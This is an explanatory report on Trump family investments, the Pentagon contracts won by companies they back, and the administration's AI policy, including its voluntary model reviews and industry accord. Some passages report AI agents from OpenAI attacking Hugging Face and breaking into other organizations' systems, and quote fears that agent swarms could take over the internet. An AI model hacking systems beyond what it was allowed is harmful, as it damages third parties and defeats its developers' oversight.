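1789 Capital bought into 25 companies in the year after it made Trump Jr. a partner, compared with six in the previous two years, according to AM 920 The Answer's *New drone maker partly owned by Trump sons hopes to win Pentagon contracts*. Most of them appeared to be seeking federal money or to have won some already. If the fund chooses companies that already seem likely to win contracts, it could own many winners even if family ties had no effect on the awards.

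Another invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose 100 startups want Pentagon contracts. Twenty have a good product and a 50% chance of winning one, and the other 80 have a 5% chance. A fund with good judgment and no political influence invests in ten of the good ones, and on average five of them win. Of the 90 companies it passed over, nine win on average: five of the remaining good ones and four of the rest. The fund's companies win 50% of the time and the others 10%, even without any favoritism.

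Family ties may not explain the federal money that went to several of these companies. The drone maker XTEND announced a multimillion-dollar Defense Department contract three months before the sons invested. PsiQuantum, a quantum computing company, had federal contracts under both Biden and Trump, and 1789 Capital was one of many investors in its $1 billion funding round in 2025. Hadrian's investors in August included JPMorganChase, Andreessen Horowitz and T. Rowe Price, which presumably judged the company promising without Trump Jr.'s advice. Trump Jr. does not sit on 1789 Capital's investment committee, so he may not choose its investments.

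Companies choose their investors too. A startup that expects to need political support in Washington has more reason to accept money from the president's sons, and such startups may be better or worse than average. The sons' money and fame can also help a company grow in ordinary ways. A fair comparison would have to match companies on their products, age, funding and past contracts, and would still leave out things only insiders know, such as how well a demonstration went.

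OSC's other borrowers are a rough comparison group. Dewey lists conditional loans of $450 million to the drone maker Neros and $150 million to the rare-earth company MP Materials, along with the larger ones to Performance Drone Works and Wolfspeed. Dewey mentions Trump family ties only for Vulcan and Hadrian. If the other borrowers have no such ties, a startup can borrow hundreds of millions of dollars without them. But a list of successful borrowers cannot show whether ties improve the odds of getting a loan. That would require knowing which companies OSC turned down and how long each applicant waited.

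Comparing companies would also miss influence over policy. According to Il Foglio, Trump Jr. has said on his podcast that when he helped Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth choose staff, he looked for candidates willing to spend more on drones. If those officials raised the whole drone budget, his companies would benefit along with their rivals, and the comparison would show no favoritism even though he had helped choose the officials.

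Evidence about whether officials skipped their normal steps is more useful for judging a single award, because it does not require a large sample. Officials do seem to have skipped steps for Vulcan's loan. Besides the request from the White House, the Post found that OSC had moved the company ahead of others in line, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. This is good evidence of special treatment, though not of the reason for it. Nobody has reported anything similar for Anduril, whose awards are far larger.

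Officials could also favor a company without skipping any steps. A spokesperson for the brothers told ABC News that they "do not seek to influence" any government decision. But *Letter to DoD IG re Corruption in Pentagon Awards Process* (2026), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, quotes Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University, who thinks officials could reasonably believe that acting against the family's financial interest is "a dangerous thing". Probably only a careful comparison of many awards would reveal this kind of favoritism.

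### What studies of political connections have found

Economists have partly solved the selection problem by studying events that suddenly change how much a connection is worth. *Politically Connected Boards of Directors and the Allocation of Procurement Contracts* (Eitan Goldman, Jörg Rocholl and Jongil So, 2013) uses the 1994 midterm election, in which Republicans took control of both houses of Congress. It sorts large American companies by whether the former politicians and officials on their boards were mostly Republicans or Democrats, then compares their federal contracts before and after the election.

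The companies with Republican boards won significantly more after the election, and those with Democratic boards significantly less. The result held after controlling for industry and other company characteristics. Companies could still have differed in ways that were not measured, but it seems unlikely that products improved across Republican-connected companies just as 1995 began.

In *Political Connections and Allocative Distortions* (2019), David Schoenherr studied South Korea after Lee Myung-bak won the presidency in 2007. Lee appointed people from his own social networks to run state-owned companies, which then gave significantly more contracts to private firms whose chief executives belonged to the same networks. The connected firms did the work worse and more often renegotiated the price upwards. If officials had favored them for a good reason, such as knowing who was reliable, these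 firms should have done better work.

Audinga Baltrunaite's *Political Contributions and Public Procurement* (2020) studies Lithuania's ban on corporate donations to political parties. After the ban, companies that had donated became about five percentage points less likely to win government tenders, relative to companies that had not. Some of her evidence suggests that donors had been getting information about their competitors' bids.

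These studies give good reason to take the suspicions about the sons' companies seriously, because they found that connections affected public contracts in three quite different democracies, including the United States. But none of the studies involved a president's children, and they measured averages over many companies, so they cannot show that any particular award was a favor.

Schoenherr's approach also suggests a test that does not require knowing why officials chose a company. In a few years, researchers should be able to check whether the sons' companies delivered on time and at the agreed price as often as their competitors. The Commerce Department waived a spending requirement for Vulcan, which is the sort of leniency to look for, but one waiver is not enough to show a pattern.

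Most of the work on this administration so far comes from journalists and watchdog groups, who usually add up awards without a comparison group. Public Citizen counted contracts won by companies that donated to the president's new White House ballroom. Fortune's *Lockheed, Palantir, and Amazon helped fund Trump’s White House ballroom* (2026) puts their total at more than $50 billion. According to Coinlive, that total covers new or expanded contracts for 14 donors in the six months after demolition for the ballroom began. The weapons maker Lockheed Martin accounted for $43.8 billion of the total.

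This count has the same weakness as the totals for the sons' companies. Lockheed had won $191 billion in federal contracts over the previous five years, according to an earlier Public Citizen study described in Bloomberg Government's *Most Trump Ballroom Donors Have Federal Contracts, Watchdog Says* (2025). That is about $19 billion every six months, so $43.8 billion is a large increase if the two studies counted contracts the same way. But Lockheed's biggest contracts cover several years of work, and a single one can easily double its half-year total. The other 13 donors together won a little over $6 billion.

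The closest match to the 1994 study would use the six companies that 1789 Capital bought into before Trump Jr. joined. The firm chose them before anyone knew who would win the 2024 election, and they gained a connection to the president's family within days of the vote. If their federal awards then grew much faster than those of similar companies, the firm's skill at picking companies would be a less convincing explanation. But six companies are too few for a reliable answer, and one large contract could determine the result, as it does in most of the published totals.

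## What the White House's AI policy consists of

Critics object to the Pentagon deals and to how little the president asks of AI companies. No measure Trump has signed since January 2025 requires companies to test an AI model, or show it to the government, before releasing it. People call the policy light-touch because the administration prefers voluntary agreements. But the administration has been much tougher on states that pass their own AI laws and on Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

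| Measure | Date | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal of President Biden's AI order | January 2025 | Agencies must undo what they did under it |
| AI Action Plan | July 2025 | Nothing from companies |
| Order against state AI laws | December 2025 | Agencies must challenge state laws and penalize some states |
| Legislative framework | March 2026 | Nothing unless Congress passes a law |
| First model-review order | Cancelled 21 May 2026 | Nothing, because Trump never signed it |
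| Second model-review order | 2 June 2026 | Agencies must set up a review that companies may join |
| Military AI memorandum | 5 or 6 June 2026 | Military and intelligence agencies must adopt AI faster, with stricter terms for suppliers |
| Order on the term "super intelligence" | 29 September 2026 | Agencies must use it in place of "artificial intelligence" |
| Industry accord | 29 September 2026 | Nothing legally, though six companies promised controls and audits |

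Most of the White House's AI policies are executive orders, which tell federal agencies what to do. An executive order can impose a duty on a private company only if an existing law gives the president that power.

### From repeal to a voluntary review

Biden's 2023 order required information-sharing with the government, according to NOTUS. Technology groups threatened to challenge it, and Trump scrapped it on his first day back in office. Days later he signed his own order, which set up a process for undoing anything agencies had already done in response to Biden's, MeriTalk reported.

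The AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. It treats AI as a race, mainly with China, and calls for the country to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers", according to Klare (2026) in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The plan states intentions, but another order from that month has more force because it bars federal agencies from using AI models with ideological biases, and companies that want federal customers have to comply.

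Meanwhile, states were passing their own AI laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones and make the states that passed them ineligible for some federal broadband money. The order did not cancel any of the laws, so companies still have to obey them unless a court or Congress intervenes. In its March 2026 framework, the White House asked Congress for national legislation on subjects such as child protection, free speech and innovation.

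The administration became more cautious after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, which defenders can fix and attackers can exploit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chair of the Federal Reserve called Wall Street executives to an urgent meeting about the model, according to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026). On 5 May the Commerce Department announced voluntary agreements with several developers to see their models before release, EY notes.

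White House officials then drafted an order asking for access 90 days before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Trump was due to sign it on 21 May in front of technology executives, but called off the event. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, adding that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. The Washington Times (2026) reported that compliance with this draft would also have been voluntary.

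The order Trump signed on 2 June, without a ceremony, cut the period to 30 days. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may then let the government examine them, which gives everyone time to repair any flaws before release. The order forbids anyone to treat this as a licensing requirement, so a company that declines can still release its model.

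Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, supported the order but wanted the reviews to be mandatory. Roll Call (2026) reported that his bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department run them. Juan Londoño of the libertarian-leaning Cato Institute liked the voluntary process, but thought that giving the NSA director so much discretion could let the government "weaponize" it against companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic.

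The military AI memorandum came later that week. It directs military and intelligence agencies to adopt the best models quickly and to buy from several vendors, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. They must also make sure that no supplier can, without prior approval, disable or change an AI system troops depend on. Klare adds that the government can end contracts with suppliers whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with administration policy. Companies that sell AI to the Pentagon therefore face more federal rules than those that sell it only to the public.

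### The September calls for a slower pace

By September, several AI executives wanted more oversight than the president did. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. He cited the attack and AI's growing ability to build its own successors, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026).

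Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that a slower pace would be worth its drawbacks, and asked the government to help with international coordination. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with both, also called for more oversight.

Trump responded on 14 September with a series of posts. "There is a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers," he wrote, adding that only China was happy about it. He called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a "HOAX". According to Boak (2026), in *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails*, he argued that the United States was far ahead of every other country, so people should not "kill the Golden Goose". He asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. He also thought a strong president was protection enough, and said his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things.

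Vice President JD Vance was suspicious of the companies for a different reason. He thought it a little weird that they were "begging the government to regulate them", and said it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". His argument is more plausible than Trump's, because large companies sometimes welcome rules that their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. But the two arguments conflict, because rules that would bankrupt the leading companies would be a poor way for them to get ahead.

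Trump's point about Anthropic also weakens his case, because stopping a company from doing something dangerous is a guardrail, and this one depends entirely on who is president.

Trump's officials disagreed about how much to regulate. Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, were open to regulation, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did not want Washington to interfere, according to Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Atlantic. Curi's *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026) reported that officials had finished a framework for reviewing some advanced models but had not published it. They were still debating whether to create an AI regulator modeled on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. A White House spokesperson called the reported tensions "fake news".

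### The accord and the task force

Trump met AI executives at the White House on 29 September. Six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term Trump had that day ordered agencies to use for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of controls:

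1. The company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities, and for attempts to hack or access other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports and oversees the fixes.

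Large banks use a similar system, but a regulator can inspect a bank and punish it if the controls fail. The accord gives nobody that power over the AI companies. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The text leaves room for turning the measures into law later.

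Some officials think the accord has legal force anyway, because they believe outside audits and reports to boards have serious consequences under securities law (Curi, 2026, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*). Presumably they mean that investors could sue a company for fraud if it hid a damning audit from them. That would help investors who lost money, but it would do less for a company like Hugging Face, which an AI model could harm whether or not Hugging Face owned shares in the model's developer.

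On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Bessent and Vance are members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). At its first official meeting, on 15 October, it adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, so it should finish around mid-February 2027.

The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). But the task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents. Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, is to build a system for AI companies to report hacks, breaches and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions). It is unclear what would happen to a company that reported late.

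The task force also asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology for a report on AI risk, as Gold (2026) first reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. The council's co-chair is David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser and a leading opponent of new AI rules. Its members include people with a great deal of money in AI, among them Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, technology investor Marc Andreessen and Michael Dell.

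On 6 November Trump announced that he was moving Wiles to a different role (Phillips, 2026, *Susie Wiles, first female White House chief of staff, to leave role*). She had coordinated AI policy for eight months, and The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* describes the gap she left. Her move probably helped the opponents of regulation, because she had been one of the most senior officials who favored some oversight.

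Trump's position on China has also shifted. In early October he rejected calls to work with Beijing on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). After meeting President Xi in Shenzhen in November, he said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), but he gave no details.

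### Where the policy is not light-touch

The government has treated Anthropic much more harshly than "light-touch" suggests. During contract talks in February 2026, Anthropic insisted that the Pentagon not use Claude to control autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of US citizens. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its use of AI. He then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which Klare describes as essentially barring it from federal contracts. By September the dispute was in federal court, and many agencies were still using Claude. ABC News reported that the government also temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models.

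The Pentagon can reasonably argue that a supplier should not decide how the military uses what it buys. But if it disliked Anthropic's terms, it could have bought from another company. Declaring Anthropic a supply chain risk went further by threatening the company's business with the rest of the government.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed them, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. A subpoena is a legal demand, unlike anything in the accord. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the task force, according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026). He is therefore helping to shape policy for companies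 his agency is investigating.

The administration is willing to intervene, but it tends to do so one company at a time. This makes Londoño's worry about discretion more serious, because companies can plan around a published rule more easily than they can predict what will anger the president or the defense secretary.

### Sacks and the technology donors

Sacks, a venture capitalist and co-host of the technology podcast "All-In", has probably influenced the policy more than anyone except the president. He was Trump's AI czar for the first year and then became an outside adviser. According to *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026), Trump weakened the 90-day review after Sacks and industry leaders warned that the long wait could slow American companies while China raced ahead.

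Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported that the May cancellation came after Sacks got involved, though the president "was also not keen" on the order. A source told Axios that Sacks then secured the 30-day limit and kept the review voluntary when others wanted it mandatory.

Sacks has a financial interest in the industry. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, argues in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) that he steered policy to the industry's benefit while holding extensive AI and crypto investments. In November 2025 the New York Times counted 708 technology investments in his financial disclosures, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. The White House had given him two ethics waivers, for crypto and AI, which let him work on policies that could affect his remaining holdings. His spokesperson told the Times that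 he had followed the rules and that government service had cost him rather than benefited him.

These holdings gave him a conflict of interest, but they do not prove that money changed his advice. An investor who believes in AI is likely to invest in AI companies and to oppose rules that might slow them down. White House spokesperson Kush Desai defended the president's contacts with technology leaders more generally, saying that Trump "has always listened to a variety of opinions" and that this had widened America's lead.

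Brad Gerstner, a frequent guest host on "All-In", helped conceive the Trump accounts to which the Dells pledged $6.25 billion. His firm, Altimeter Capital, led the 2025 funding round for the magnet maker Vulcan. These overlapping ties are a reason to ask who talks to whom, but they are not evidence that anyone asked for a favor.

Technology executives have also given heavily to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports Trump. In September 2026 The Lever, an investigative news outlet, linked about $50 million of contributions to the death of a rule proposed under Biden. The rule would have required AI companies to report regularly on their development of the technology. Raw Story's *'Blockbuster story' links $50 million pro-Trump contributions to death of major safeguard* (2026) lists these gifts from 2025:

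| Donor | Month | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for Humanity, a company linked to Sam Altman | January | $5 million |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, investors in OpenAI | March | $9 million |
| Elon Musk | June | $5 million |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna | September | $25 million |

These add up to $44 million, and the rest of the $50 million may be gifts to Trump's inaugural fund. The administration formally withdrew the rule less than three months after the Brockmans' gift.

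The rule was probably doomed eight months before the Brockmans gave any money, because it was meant to carry out Biden's AI order, which Trump revoked on his first day in office. That makes the timing less suspicious. The money could still have bought goodwill for later decisions, such as the one in May 2026. Brockman has described his political giving as support for policies that advance American innovation.

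The Lever also reported that AI companies had campaigned against the rule, though they now claim they always welcomed federal regulation. This is probably more embarrassing for them than the donations, and it somewhat supports Vance's suspicion of their motives.

### The case for and against

The administration's best argument is competition with China. If powerful AI determines the outcome of future wars or cyberattacks, a country that slows its AI development alone could become less safe. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon cyber official whom Klare quotes, thinks China may be closer to its own version of Mythos than many American policymakers hope.

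How much a review would shorten the American lead depends on what companies do while they wait. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American companies are six months ahead and the government holds every new model for 90 days. The public would get each model three months later, so the lead in released models would fall to three months. With a 30-day review, it would fall to five. In either case, the lead would then hold steady if companies could build the next model while the government examined the last one. It would keep shrinking only if they needed the revenue or experience from one release before they could build the next.

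There is also an economic argument. Boak reports that AI construction has accounted for a large share of economic growth in Trump's second term. Stocks slipped on the Monday after Amodei's essay because a slower buildout would reduce demand for chips and construction materials. A rule that stopped much of this investment would be expensive, but requiring audits would probably stop very little of it.

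Officials also worry about regulating too early. Scott Kupor, who heads the federal personnel agency and helps lead the task force, told Curi that the worst approach would be assuming "a static set of knowledge" and writing rules with unintended consequences. This is a real danger because AI changes so quickly; a 2024 law might not have anticipated swarms of agents attacking other companies. Sacks says "a thicket of laws" already applies to AI, and the FTC's investigation is an example.

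Under the voluntary approach, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all put top models through the Commerce Department's reviews, Curi's sources told her. A mandatory system might have taken years to pass Congress and survive court challenges.

The best argument against the policy is that a company that delays a model to fix a safety problem can lose customers to rivals that release theirs first. Each company might prefer that everyone slow down but be unwilling to do so alone. Binding rules are the usual solution to this kind of problem, which would explain why executives might sincerely ask for regulation of their own industry.

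Self-policing also relies on executives listening to bad news from their own staff. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the accord that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings. Months later, the company's models started breaking into other organizations' systems. The people those models harm may have had no say in whether to take the risk.

Many Americans are unconvinced by the companies' promises. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports a September Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. *Trump, Big AI go all-in together* (Basu, 2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 74% said they lacked trust in AI executives. Polls are a poor guide to how dangerous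 AI is, but they matter here because the policy asks the public to trust the companies.

The China argument is a strong objection to a long mandatory delay, but a much weaker one to mandatory audits and incident reports, which a company can complete while it keeps working. Congress could limit such a law to the most advanced models, as the June order does, to spare small companies the cost. The six companies that signed the accord have already promised the audits, so a law requiring them would cost those companies little if they keep that promise.

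## Whether the AI policy and the business gains are connected

The president and his sons own assets that rise in value when companies spend more on AI, and the president has rejected rules that might slow that spending. House Oversight Committee Democrats (2026) warned of "policy decisions that benefit the President's stock portfolio rather than the public interest".

Representative Jamie Raskin (2026), the top Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, goes further in a letter to 1789 Capital. He thinks only political influence and corruption could explain the firm's success. He points out that it managed about $150 million before it recruited Trump Jr. and now reportedly manages over $3 billion. He also quotes the president as saying that his sons have "inside information" with "almost anything they do". Three months after the letter, the president helped the chief executive of Nvidia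 get his job back, and the president's own Nvidia shares jumped in value.

The accusation combines three claims:

1. The light-touch policy raises the value of the family's assets.
2. The assets influence the policy.
3. The policy won the companies their Pentagon deals.

The AI policy probably makes the Trump family richer, but there is almost no evidence that it led to the Pentagon deals. It is much harder to tell whether the family's assets influence the policy.

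### Which AI rules would have applied to the four deals

Most of the main proposals of 2025 and 2026 cover only the developers of the most advanced models. California's 2025 law on frontier AI and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The June 2026 order covers models that are unusually good at hacking, and the September accord covers the six companies that signed it. Some state laws regulate particular uses of AI, such as hiring and lending, but these laws have little to do with weapons. The European Union's AI Act exempts military systems.

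A common estimate of the work needed to train a model is:

calculations = 6 × adjustable numbers in the model × pieces of training data

If a robot company trained a model with 7 billion adjustable numbers on a trillion pieces of data (both figures are invented), the training would take about 4 × 10²² calculations, or roughly 1/2,400 of the threshold. A model that only recognizes drones in video could be far smaller.

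| Company | Would rules on advanced models apply? | Government decisions that matter more |
|---|---|---|
| Vulcan Elements | No | Federal loans, policy on Chinese magnets |
| Foundation | Only indirectly, if its robots used another company's advanced model | Rules on autonomous weapons, the robot import ban |
| Powerus | Probably not | Spending on interceptors, the drone import ban |
| Dell | Not when it resells Office licences | How the Pentagon buys software |

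A 2023 Pentagon directive requires senior officials to review some weapons that can choose and attack targets by themselves. A stricter version could delay Foundation's and Powerus's products. But the September calls for a slower pace, which Trump dismissed, were about advanced AI models.

In its June 2026 memorandum, the administration told the military to adopt AI faster, which could help companies that sell AI-enabled weapons. The memorandum cannot explain the four deals, which all predate it, but Powerus won its larger Air Force award a month after it was issued.

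Defense spending explains the robot and drone deals much better than the lack of AI regulation does. The Pentagon could spend $1.1 billion on cheap attack drones even if Congress required audits of advanced AI models. But drone makers would lose those sales if Congress canceled the program, however little the government regulated AI.

### What the family owns in AI

The connection is much more direct for the family's other holdings. The president's largest known AI investment is in Nvidia, whose chips do most of the computing in AI data centers. By the end of August 2026 he held $13 million to $62 million of its stock, according to a Washington Post estimate reported in The Straits Times' *Trump’s Nvidia stake ballooned to as much as US$62m* (2026). Twenty months earlier, his stake was worth between $615,000 and $1.3 million. The range is wide because his filings list each trade only as a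 dollar range.

He also owns shares in companies that build and supply data centers. *As Trump promotes data centers, he holds millions in data center stock* (2026), by the watchdog group CREW, found that he held $2.9 million to $9.5 million in 11 such companies at the end of 2025, compared with $86,000 to $415,000 in the same companies a year earlier. CREW left out giants such as Microsoft and Google, which would add tens of millions of dollars. Herald Economy reported that his purchases after the September calls for a slowdown also included the chipmaker Texas Instruments and the data-center supplier Credo.

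The New York Times reported on 30 November that the Trump family had about ten financial and business links to Nvidia, according to *NYT* (2026), an English summary by the Korean broadcaster SBS News. The president had bought Nvidia stock and bonds at least 80 times, for up to $80.5 million in total, and had invested in CoreWeave, a cloud company in which Nvidia is a major shareholder.

1789 Capital has backed several of the same companies as Nvidia, including the data center developer Crusoe, the AI startup Reflection AI and SpaceX. Tangermann (2026) writes in *Trump's Deep Financial Ties to Nvidia Should Be a National Scandal* that 1789 Capital is heavily invested in Nvidia itself, but the Times described investments the two companies share. Rules on advanced models could apply to Reflection, which trains large models, and to SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in February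 2026. 1789 Capital's $1.2 billion fund for data centers and similar property depends on AI less directly, through demand for the buildings.

American Data Centers, which Robert Reich emphasized in Truthdig, is a weaker example than its name suggests. Trump's sons helped launch it in early 2025, but within weeks it became American Bitcoin, a bitcoin-mining company controlled by the data center operator Hut 8. Eric Trump is American Bitcoin's chief strategy officer.

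According to *젠슨 황 복귀 도운 트럼프, 엔비디아에 1000억원대 투자* (정, 2026), Hut 8 plans a large Texas data center with Nvidia's newest chips, and Nvidia will reportedly rent computing power there. But most of the profit should go to Hut 8's shareholders, and Eric Trump's known stake is in its bitcoin-mining subsidiary. Slower AI development might even help that subsidiary, because bitcoin miners compete with AI data centers for electricity.

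Trump Media's merger, which Democracy Now! valued at $6 billion, may be the most speculative of these ventures. The merger partner hopes to build a nuclear fusion plant to power AI data centers.

Some of 1789 Capital's biggest gains had nothing to do with AI. According to Raskin's letter, the betting site Polymarket was worth $300 million when the firm invested and is now worth $15 billion. In the summer of 2025, the Justice Department closed an investigation of the site, and regulators approved a purchase that let it return to the United States. The firm also bought a $5 million stake in the e-cigarette maker Juul four months before the Food and Drug Administration authorized Juul's products. If political influence helped the firm in these cases, it did not do so through AI policy.

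### How slower AI or looser exports would change these values

Investors pay for a company's future profits, so small changes in expected growth can have a large effect on its share price. A standard formula for a steadily growing company is:

share price = next year's profit per share ÷ (required return − growth rate)

Suppose a chipmaker expects to earn $1 per share next year, and its investors want a 10% annual return. A share is worth about $33 if they expect profits to grow by 7% a year forever, but only $25 if they expect 6%. Lowering expected growth by one percentage point cuts the price by a quarter. On a stake of $13 million to $62 million, that would be a loss of about $3 million to $16 million.

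A real slowdown in AI development could easily hurt the president's portfolio, but mandatory audits probably would not. His holdings therefore give him a good reason to oppose a slowdown, but little reason to oppose the kind of audits the companies have already accepted.

Data center owners can lose even more, because they usually borrow heavily. If a $100 million building carries $70 million of debt and its value falls by 15%, its owners lose half their money. The managers of 1789 Capital's data center fund would have some protection, because at the usual 2% fee the fund would pay them $24 million a year even if its buildings lost value.

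Export rules can open or close the Chinese market to Nvidia. In August 2025 Trump confirmed a deal that let Nvidia sell some chips there if the US government got 15% of the revenue. In December he said Nvidia could also sell the H200, its second-best AI chip, for a 25% fee. In May 2026 the US government approved H200 sales to about ten Chinese companies. Duprey (2026), in *Trump Bought Up to $5 Million of Nvidia Stock*, put the potential market at $50 billion.

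If Nvidia sold $50 billion of chips to China every year, paid the 25% fee, and spent $15 billion making them, it would keep $22.5 billion before tax. If investors valued the company at 20 times its profit, those sales would add $450 billion, or nearly 8% of the $5.7 trillion Nvidia was worth in May. Its shares rose 4% on the news. Investors may have expected smaller sales, or may have already bought in December, when Trump announced the policy. A 4% rise on the $12.5 million to $58 million of stock that Trump held at the end of 2025 is worth about $500,000 to $2.3 million.

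Looser export rules could hurt some of the family's other investments. When advanced chips are scarce, sales to China leave fewer for American data centers, so Crusoe might have to wait longer or pay more for them.

### The timing of the Nvidia trades

CNBC counted 103 trades in Nvidia stock by the president's accounts between January 2025 and August 2026, worth $27 million to $97.5 million in total. *Trump's accounts made 103 Nvidia trades worth up to $97.5M* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists several made around the time of important events. IBTimes UK's *Trump Bought Nvidia Stock* covers the two trades from early 2026.

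| Date | Trade | Event nearby |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2025 | Bought $1 million to $5 million | Nvidia's chief executive visited the White House two days later |
| August 2025 | Bought $5 million to $25 million | Trump had confirmed the 15% deal a week earlier |
| 4 December 2025 | Sold up to $1 million | Trump allowed H200 sales four days later |
| 6 January 2026 | Bought $500,000 to $1 million | The Commerce Department formalized the H200 policy a week later |
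| 10 February 2026 | Bought $1 million to $5 million | Another regulatory decision came within about a week |
| 18 May 2026 | Sold $500,001 to $1 million | Five days earlier, Trump had reportedly received a briefing on the chief executive |

These trades look less suspicious individually. The accounts made the largest purchase after the news was public. In December they sold shares just before good news, the opposite of what someone with inside information would do. The January purchase came a month after Trump announced the H200 policy, so any investor could have bought for the same reason.

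The May sale followed a briefing, reported by the New York Times, about Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese spy. Trump denied that the briefing happened. The accounts sold less than a tenth of Trump's Nvidia shares and bought smaller amounts in the days before and after, so the trades did little to protect him from a scandal.

The accounts also traded so often that coincidences were likely. They made 103 trades in about 84 weeks, or 1.23 a week on average. If the trades had happened at random, the chance of at least one in the week before any given event would be:

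1 − e^(−1.23) = 71%

The real chance is somewhat lower because many trades fall on the same day, and much lower for trades above $1 million. Still, a reporter could probably find an Nvidia trade in the week before most policy announcements. The same is true of other companies. For example, NOTUS reported that the accounts sold $1.1 million to $5.3 million of stock in the data company Palantir in February 2026, the month Palantir reached a billion-dollar agreement with the Department of Homeland Security.

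The Trump Organization says the managers use direct indexing, buying the individual stocks in an index instead of shares in an index fund. They can then sell stocks that have fallen to reduce the owner's taxes, while still roughly matching the market. This produces thousands of trades. *Trump's 3,711 trades point to multiple stock-market strategies*, a review for Fortune, found that about 90% of the companies in one filing were in the Russell 3000, a very broad index of American stocks. Many trades also took place on days when major indexes added or removed companies. Professional managers who reviewed the data for CBS News saw similar signs.

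There is also an innocent explanation for Trump's increased trading. His accounts made more than 21,000 trades in 2025, compared with about 500 in his whole first term. Raw Story's *Trump's $100 million stock trading rally fueled by favorable court ruling* describes a New York Times analysis that traced the increase largely to an appeals court decision, presumably the August 2025 ruling that threw out a civil fraud penalty of about $500 million and left him with more money to invest.

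### Why independent managers are not a blind trust

The Trump Organization told PBS News Hour that the president's investments are in "fully discretionary accounts". It says the accounts' managers have "sole and exclusive authority" over every investment decision. The White House has said much the same.

A blind trust also hides an official's investments from him, so that he cannot favor them. Trump can know what he owns because he signs public reports that list the trades. NOTUS found that on 8 May 2026 he personally certified a report covering more than 3,500 trades.

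Much of Trump's wealth is in a revocable trust, which he can change or cancel. He is its sole beneficiary, according to Public Citizen, and Trump Jr. runs it instead of an independent trustee. Even if neither of them picks stocks, they could presumably replace a manager they didn't like. Eric Trump claimed that "all of our assets are invested in a blind trust", Fortune reported. The New York Times found no indication of one, according to the Daily Beast's *Trump Hit With Bombshell Demand Over Staggering Stock Trades*.

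In an interview for *Trump Discloses Hundreds of Stock Trades, Including Nvidia, SpaceX* (Mollman, 2026), former White House ethics lawyer Richard Painter distinguished the concern that the president might pursue policies that raise the value of his stocks from the concern that someone might trade on confidential government information. Independent managers, if they really are independent, are a good safeguard against such trading, but they don't address the policy concern, because the president can help a company whose shares he already owns without ordering a trade.

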